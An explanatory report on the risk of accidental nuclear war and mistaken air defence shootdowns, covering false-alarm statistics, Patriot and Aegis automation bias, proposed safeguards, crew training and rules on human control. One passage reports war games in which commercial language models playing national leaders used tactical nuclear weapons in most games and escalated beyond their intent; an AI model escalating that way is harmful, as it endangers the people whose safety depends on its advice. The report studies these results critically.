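### Estimates of the risk of accidental nuclear war

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's data to estimate a chance of about 50% that a false alarm serious enough to trigger a nuclear attack would occur during a lengthy crisis. They assumed a policy of "launch on warning", which means firing before the enemy's missiles arrive.

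A rough calculation shows where such a number could come from. If serious alarms occur independently at an average rate r, the chance of at least one during a crisis of length T is

1 − e^(−rT)

Hart and Goldwater reported four higher-level alarms in the preceding 21 months, or about 2.3 a year. At that rate, a crisis lasting about three and a half months would have a 50% chance of including at least one. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, counts six NORAD false alarms in three years, a similar rate of two a year.

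Alarms of that kind were therefore common enough to support the estimate. The doubtful part is the assumption that leaders would act on one. If they act on only some of them, the risk in the same crisis falls quickly:

| Chance that leaders launch after a serious alarm | Chance of accidental war in the crisis |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 1% | 0.7% |

Leaders did not launch after any of the four alarms. With so few cases, the chance of a launch after a false alarm could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level, which would make the risk in the crisis about 31%. The four alarms also came when the superpowers were not in direct confrontation and officers found an attack hard to believe.

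Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled the United States and Russia in more detail. They used a fault tree, which breaks an accident into the steps that must all go wrong, and treated false alarms as random events with an average rate. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, notes that engineers use such methods for nuclear power and spaceflight, but that they are hard to apply to nuclear deterrence. Nobody can measure how often a president would believe a false warning, whereas engineers can test a valve thousands of times.

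A crisis matters so much in the model because Barrett and colleagues assume, in the *Appendix and Supplement* to their paper (2013), that an indication from one sensor system could then be enough for leaders to conclude that an attack is under way. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the satellites and the radars each falsely indicate an attack for ten minutes once a month, and that their faults are unrelated. Both would show an attack at the same time only about once in 180 years, but leaders who accept either one alone would face about 24 convincing false alarms a year.

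Barrett and colleagues assume that present warning systems and procedures date from about 1975. The absence of an accidental nuclear war in the 51 years since then rules out only a constant risk above about 6% a year, at the 95% confidence level. Annual risks of 1% and one in a million both fit the record, and the selection problem weakens even the upper limit. The model is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for estimating how likely a war is. Barrett and colleagues found that giving leaders more time to assess an alarm reduced the modelled risk, as did lowering the alert level part of the time. They caution that either change might affect the risk of a deliberate war.

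### War games with people and with language models

War games let researchers watch people make decisions in crises that have never happened. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describe a game about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous weapons. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also switched their forces to more autonomous settings to signal resolve.

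That second finding matters for missile defence because a commander might put a battery in automatic mode partly to show an opponent that attacking is pointless. Doing so would also remove a check on mistakes at the most dangerous moment. But this was a single exploratory game, and the players knew that nobody would die. It shows how such an escalation could happen but can't be used to estimate how often it would.

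Researchers have since let language models play the leaders. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the results of a tournament of 21 nuclear crisis games between three commercial models. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. In most games, at least one action also escalated further than the model had intended.

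These results are weak evidence about missile defence because the models chose national policies from written descriptions. They did not classify radar tracks, query IFF or decide whether two reports came from one sensor. Their choices may reflect the wording of the game or the fiction and strategy texts in their training data, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The games would be more relevant to a government that planned to ask such a model for advice in a crisis. To learn about air defence, researchers would need to give a model or a crew a stream of mostly harmless tracks and count how often it recommends a wrong shot.

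### How better warning can steady a crisis

A government without reliable warning may be more dangerous than one whose warning system sometimes raises false alarms. A government that fears a surprise attack could destroy its forces on the ground has a reason to fire first in a crisis, or to let junior commanders fire without orders. Reliable warning lets it move its bombers and leaders to safety and wait. During the 1980 false alarms, Strategic Air Command could start its bombers' engines and then stop them. A government that relied on striking first would have had no such harmless step.

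Better sensors also helped to end the alarms. In 1979 and 1980, satellite and radar data contradicted the false warnings on officers' screens within minutes. Without that data, officers would have had only the screens to go on. Earlier detection gives them more time to compare the two, and information from the other side can also help. Norway changed its notification procedures after 1995. When it launched another research rocket four years later, Russia's sensors detected it and confirmed that it posed no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time*.

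A government whose defences can shoot down a few missiles doesn't have to decide before they land whether to retaliate. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. The drones took hours to arrive, Israel and its partners shot down nearly everything, and Israel replied with one limited strike. If many of the missiles had hit cities, the pressure for a larger war would have been much greater. Missile defence wasn't the only reason Israel's response was limited, since Iran had signalled the attack in advance and the United States pressed Israel to hold back.

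The main counterargument is that people act more readily on a system they trust. *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (2005) argues that repairing Russia's early-warning system would probably increase the risk of an accidental launch. One reason, according to Podvig's history, is that Soviet operators who knew their equipment was unreliable tended to treat strange signals as faults. In the experiments on automation bias, people also caught a smaller share of an aid's mistakes when it was nearly always right.

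However, distrust of sensors is a poor safeguard in a crisis, because a government that can't rely on them may rely on its fears instead. Whether better warning reduces the danger depends largely on what the government plans to do with the extra minutes. If it uses them to protect its forces and compare sensors, it has more time to discover that an alarm is false. Better sensors also make it practical to launch before the first missile lands, but a government that plans to do so must base the whole decision on the warning.

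Russia's published doctrine has moved towards the second use. Since 2020 it has allowed nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. In 2024 Russia extended this to a massive launch of "air and space attack means". Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to leave opponents uncertain, and thinks the underlying procedures have probably not changed. But the broader category appears to include aircraft, cruise missiles and drones, which are harder to tell from harmless traffic than ballistic missiles are.

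## Which safeguards have evidence behind them

A useful safeguard has to make wrong shots rarer without blocking many right ones, because a crew that distrusts everything on its screen will spare airliners but let missiles through. Experiments support some of the safeguards that researchers and militaries have proposed, while the case for others rests on arithmetic or on what went wrong in a single shootdown.

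### Showing how reliable a label is

An operator who knows how often a label is wrong has less reason to trust it too much or too little. Researchers have tested this idea mainly with simulated aids for infantry. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a coded query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. If no answer comes, the device shows "unknown", which, as with IFF, could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed.

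In a 2009 experiment, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 people a combat identification aid, varied its reliability, and told half of them how reliable it was. Those who knew adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately when the reliability changed. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises three experiments for the Canadian military. People's trust did not always match the aid's reliability, but it still guided how they used the aid. In the third experiment, a graphic that degraded along with the aid's reliability made people better at telling friends from enemies. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined identity and reliability than when it showed them separately. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson also favoured a combined display in a 2011 paper.

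Some live-fire evidence suggests that an aid's reliability matters. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers wore goggles that dimmed their view and fired rifles fitted with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Both the dimming and the aid's reliability had a significant effect.

A reliability display takes almost no time to read, but it has to show the right percentage, which depends on the mix of friends and enemies. Suppose a friendly soldier's transponder fails to answer 20% of the time and an enemy never answers. If friends and enemies are equally common, 83% of the targets that don't answer are enemies. If friends outnumber enemies ten to one, only 33% are. An air defence display that used a fixed percentage from a trial would likewise mislead its crew whenever the mix of aircraft differed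 from the trial's.

An accurate reliability figure can also make a crew too cautious. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) studied people who searched sonar images for mines with an automated aid, and told one group about changes in its false-alarm rate. They explain that designers set such aids to risk false alarms rather than miss a target, and that many false alarms may lower users' trust. In the earlier calculation for Iraq in 2003, only 27% of a very accurate computer's hostile labels were right. A crew that knew this might stop responding to the labels. But if letting a missile through would do ten times as much harm as a wrong shot, the crew should fire at any target with more than a 9% chance of being hostile. The display would therefore need to show this firing threshold as well as the reliability of the labels.

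### Sending the evidence and asking for a second source

If units share the evidence for an identification and where it came from, they can avoid counting one observation twice. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* describes other problems with such evidence: it may be imprecise or belong to a neighbouring object, sources may conflict, and the object may be of an unlisted type. A crew that receives only the word "hostile" can't tell whether any of these problems applies.

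The support for tagging each report with its origin is mostly mathematical, and the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown shows the safeguard's limits. Tags would have correctly shown the Patriot command centre that two different radars had reported a missile, but not that the same interference might have been affecting both. Tags also use bandwidth, and older equipment may be unable to read them.

A stricter rule would forbid a crew to fire until a second, independent source agrees. Suppose each of two sensors recognises 95% of missiles and mislabels one friendly aircraft in 100,000. If both must agree, the defence recognises only about 90% of missiles, so it misses about twice as many. If the sensors err independently, wrong labels fall to one in ten billion friendly aircraft. If one in ten of the first sensor's mistakes has a cause that also makes the second sensor wrong, they fall only to about one in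 a million. That is a tenth of the rate for a single sensor, but 10,000 times the rate for independent sensors.

A rule requiring a second source before firing would have stopped the isolated Patriot battery from shooting down the Tornado, because the battery had none. It would also have stopped the battery from defending itself against a real missile. Commanders could require a second source only when there is time to consult one, but then the rule would give no protection in the most hurried decisions.

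### Warnings of failed equipment

On USS Gettysburg, the watch took missing replies as information about the jets. A warning that IFF or a data link has failed would address that mistake. The Navy is repairing the faults, but a warning would still be useful because a repaired system can fail again.

A computer could detect a general IFF failure by querying aircraft whose identity it already knows. If friendly aircraft fail to answer a working system 2% of the time, and the failures are unrelated, three in a row will fail to answer only eight times in a million. Three failures in a row would therefore strongly suggest that the fault is on the ship. To detect a data link failure, each unit could send a short message at fixed intervals and raise an alarm when an expected message from another unit does not arrive.

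Such tests would not have found the Tornado's failed transponder, because a fault in one aircraft does not affect the battery's own equipment. A warning light is also an automated aid. If crews learn that it always lights up when IFF fails, they may take a dark light as proof that IFF works. Skitka's students missed 41% of the events that their aid failed to signal. The warning does not delay crews, but a false one could lead them to disregard valid evidence and hold fire against a missile. No published trial seems to have measured either effect on air defence crews.

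### Safe-return corridors

Corridors for returning aircraft give crews a way to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF has failed, but the record is discouraging. The Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures, and PS752 had military approval to depart. In both cases, the defending crew lacked the information it needed to identify the aircraft by its compliance.

A corridor works only if every crew also has the current route and a radar that places aircraft correctly on the map, which the misaligned radar near Tehran did not do.

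However, an enemy who learns the corridor's route can send a cruise missile along it. Commanders can limit this risk by changing the route often, but after each change a pilot or crew may still have the old one. They could also protect only objects in the corridor whose speed and height are possible for an aircraft. This would exclude a ballistic missile crossing the corridor, but also a jet whose speed the radar had measured wrongly.

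### Approving a shot and stopping one

Semi-automatic mode addresses both unchecked misidentifications and unintended launches. Its benefit is more certain for unintended launches. In 2003, the tactical director's order to ready the launchers caused them to fire, which a separate approval step would have prevented.

How much human approval helps depends on the person giving it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which people identified targets as enemies or civilian allies and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Accuracy fell by about 20% in both. People were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the bad advice led them to spare enemies more than to attack allies. If air defence crews behave in the same way, human approval would prevent some wrong shots even with a poor aid, but crews would also miss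 more missiles. These were simulations, though, and West Point cadets resisted wrong advice much better than civilians did.

In a research brief on Army and Navy practice for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher's conclusion that with badly trained staff a semi-automatic system "is de facto a fully automated system". Approval also takes time, and a 10-second approval would use about a fifth of the 53 seconds available against the subsonic missile in the earlier example.

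Stop-fire authority addresses a different failure, in which somebody knows the right identity but can't prevent the shot, as happened when Gettysburg fired. The best evidence that it can work comes from aircraft carriers, where even junior sailors can halt a landing.

A pilot told to abandon a landing can usually fly round and try again, whereas halting a shot at a real missile may let the missile hit its target. Suppose 20 people can stop an engagement, and each would wrongly stop one in 200 engagements of real missiles. If their mistakes are independent, together they will wrongly stop nearly 10% of those engagements. Commanders could reduce the risk by giving the authority only to people with their own evidence, or by making a stop lapse after a few seconds unless the person gives a reason. In either case, the stop has to reach the firing crew directly. The interceptors hit the F/A-18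 over Iraq less than ten seconds after launch, too soon for a message to pass through several headquarters.

### Two services with similar machines

Kahn and colleagues compared Patriot and Aegis because the two systems can automate much the same tasks but the Army and the Navy have used them very differently.

| | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | One mode | Separate functions for querying IFF, assigning identities and deleting false tracks, which crews can switch on separately |
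| Automatic firing | Available, and the default in Army guidance of 2002 | Available within limits the crew sets |
| Who identifies a track | Mainly the system, with operators who learned to trust it | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Attitude in training | Rote drills and fast reactions | Equipment may be faulty, and the watch is responsible |

The Army justified the default in its guidance on the grounds that a ballistic missile leaves little time for a decision. The brief concludes that organisations can build automation bias into their routines, and that the Navy's emphasis on human judgement reduces this risk but other risks remain, as the Vincennes case showed.

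The comparison can't show which service is safer. Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 2003, while Aegis cruisers mistakenly shot down one in 1988 and another in 2024, a month after the brief appeared. To compare the rates, researchers would need to know how many friendly and civilian aircraft each service's crews saw in similar conditions. Ships and land batteries also face different threats, have different crews, and may be connected to their networks differently. But the brief provides good evidence that buying a machine with a semi-automatic mode does not determine how people will use it.

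According to Hawley, the Army later added a Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the room from which a Navy Aegis cruiser fights, to the Patriot battalion's command post. The centre would decide when to fire, because the Army had accepted that leaving the decision to "two people inside a van" was no longer viable. Whether a larger team can help depends on whether it has time to compare evidence, which several people could do in a minute but hardly in ten seconds. Hawley says the crew who shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, whereas the British inquiry put it at about a minute.

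In 2006 the Army tested the centre with new software, PDB-6, which was meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. Dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks, lost connections and mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still frequent. These results give little reason to expect software and a new command post to solve the problem by themselves. But the crews had completed their training events without reaching the required performance, so the test couldn't show how well the same equipment would work with competent crews.

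### Hawley's case for longer training

Hawley argues that automation makes an operator's job harder to learn, because the operator has to understand both the air battle and the ways in which the computer can misread it. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, compared how long it took different people to qualify:

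| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer who controls engagements | About 8 months |
| US enlisted Patriot operator | About 9 months, with more than half of the initial course spent on maintenance |
| Israeli Patriot officer who controls engagements | At least 31 months, including time in a unit |
| US air traffic controller for long-distance routes | 28 to 40 months |

They cite research suggesting that a beginner needs about 5,000 hours of closely supervised practice to reach the lowest level of expertise. A US officer who practised 40 hours a week for all eight months would get only about 1,400 hours.

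The quality of the practice matters too. Hawley and colleagues found that much of the training in Army units was "free play", in which crews worked through a scenario with no expert to explain their mistakes. They wanted expert instructors, detailed reviews after each exercise, and exams that test the whole job instead of separate tasks. Scenarios should include surprises, but trainees recognise a scenario after about three uses and start to play it like a game. Trainers therefore need many scenarios, and they have to teach crews to expect new kinds of failure rather than memorise old ones.

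Crews also need to know when the automation is likely to be wrong. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder (2005), who found that people can manage imperfect automation if they know in advance how and why it fails. Skitka similarly found that teaching students about automation errors reduced those errors but did not eliminate them. However, Hawley and colleagues doubt whether even well-prepared operators can always tell which recommendations to distrust.

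Interviews with Patriot soldiers support part of this case. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 operators, trainers and evaluators, who ranked eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission. On a scale where 8 is the worst, not understanding how the system works averaged 6.9 and automation bias averaged 3.0, although the warrant officers, who are technical specialists, seemed more worried about automation bias than the others. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that soldiers who know more about the system may be more aware of the potential for bias. People may also fail to notice their own bias. The rankings are opinions, so they don't show which problem causes the most wrong shots.

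The evidence suggests that longer training helps, but it is incomplete. The table compares hours of training but doesn't show how many mistakes crews made, and Israeli crews and air traffic controllers differ from US Patriot crews in many other ways. The Army could learn more by giving some crews the longer course and others the current one, then testing both groups on the same new scenarios, including some with harmless aircraft that look like missiles.

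The main drawback of longer training is that it requires more people. A soldier who serves for four years and qualifies after eight months gives 40 months of qualified service. One who qualifies after 31 months gives 17, so the Army would need more than twice as many trainees to keep the same number of crews. The loss could be smaller, because trainees can do other useful work in their units. Unlike a longer review or a second source, training takes no time away from the decision, and it could let a crew check a track faster.

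### Whether human control is only nominal

Bode and Watts doubt that better training can solve the problem. They argue that human control of air defences has become "meaningless" in two senses. Operators often can't deliberate, because the systems are fast and the tasks complex, and their control has lost meaning over time as designers have given more of the work to machines. Operators are left with a small but "impossibly complex" role. They think decades of use have made this arrangement seem normal before diplomats have agreed how much human control the law should require.

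Bode and Watts set three conditions for real control. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's choice. They want international law to make these conditions a limit on new weapons. They consider strict training necessary but "not a panacea".

Their evidence comes from a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a detailed study of failures involving four of them. It is convincing evidence that a person at the console may have too little time or information to make a real choice, but it can't establish how often human control works, because cases in which an operator rejected a false missile identification seldom become public. The Patriot battery that held fire on the second F/A-18 in 2003 is a rare documented example.

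The usual reply is that crews could not stop the missiles without automation. In the simulation by Jones and colleagues, a hypersonic missile left only a minute and a half for all 17 decisions. A crew that took time to judge carefully might avoid shooting down a friendly aircraft but lose the ship to a missile.

This reply answers a demand to remove automation, but Bode and Watts propose only limits on adding more. The harder disagreement is over when a person must exercise control. A commander might decide in advance to allow automatic fire for ten minutes, only at objects too fast to be aircraft, in airspace closed to friendly flights. That is a considered human decision, although nobody reviews each shot. Bode and Watts give most weight to control at the moment of use. The mode error behind the F/A-18 launch supports them, because commanders had chosen the automatic mode beforehand. Control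 in advance is therefore more convincing if the permission expires automatically and the screen clearly shows that it is in force.

### What the rules require

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, adequate training and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

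The Pentagon's 2023 directive binds American forces, including those that use Patriot and Aegis, but not other countries' forces. It does not require a person to approve each shot. It requires a special review by senior officials for some autonomous weapons, but exempts operator-supervised systems that defend staffed bases or ships against sudden or very heavy attacks. Because the directive is a policy rather than a law, the Pentagon can revise it without a vote in Congress.

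The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader but weaker, because it is not legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues' West Point study. It urges governments to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A government could apply it to existing air defences, but could also argue that older software with fixed rules isn't AI.

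The provisional text of a United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, includes a directive to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The text is not binding. The group works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement, and any resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined. If the treaty covered weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, it might apply to an air defence system in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

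The law of war already applies to every air defence crew, and it requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. What is feasible depends on the time and equipment available, so a crew with four minutes and a working link has to check more than one with ten seconds and no link.
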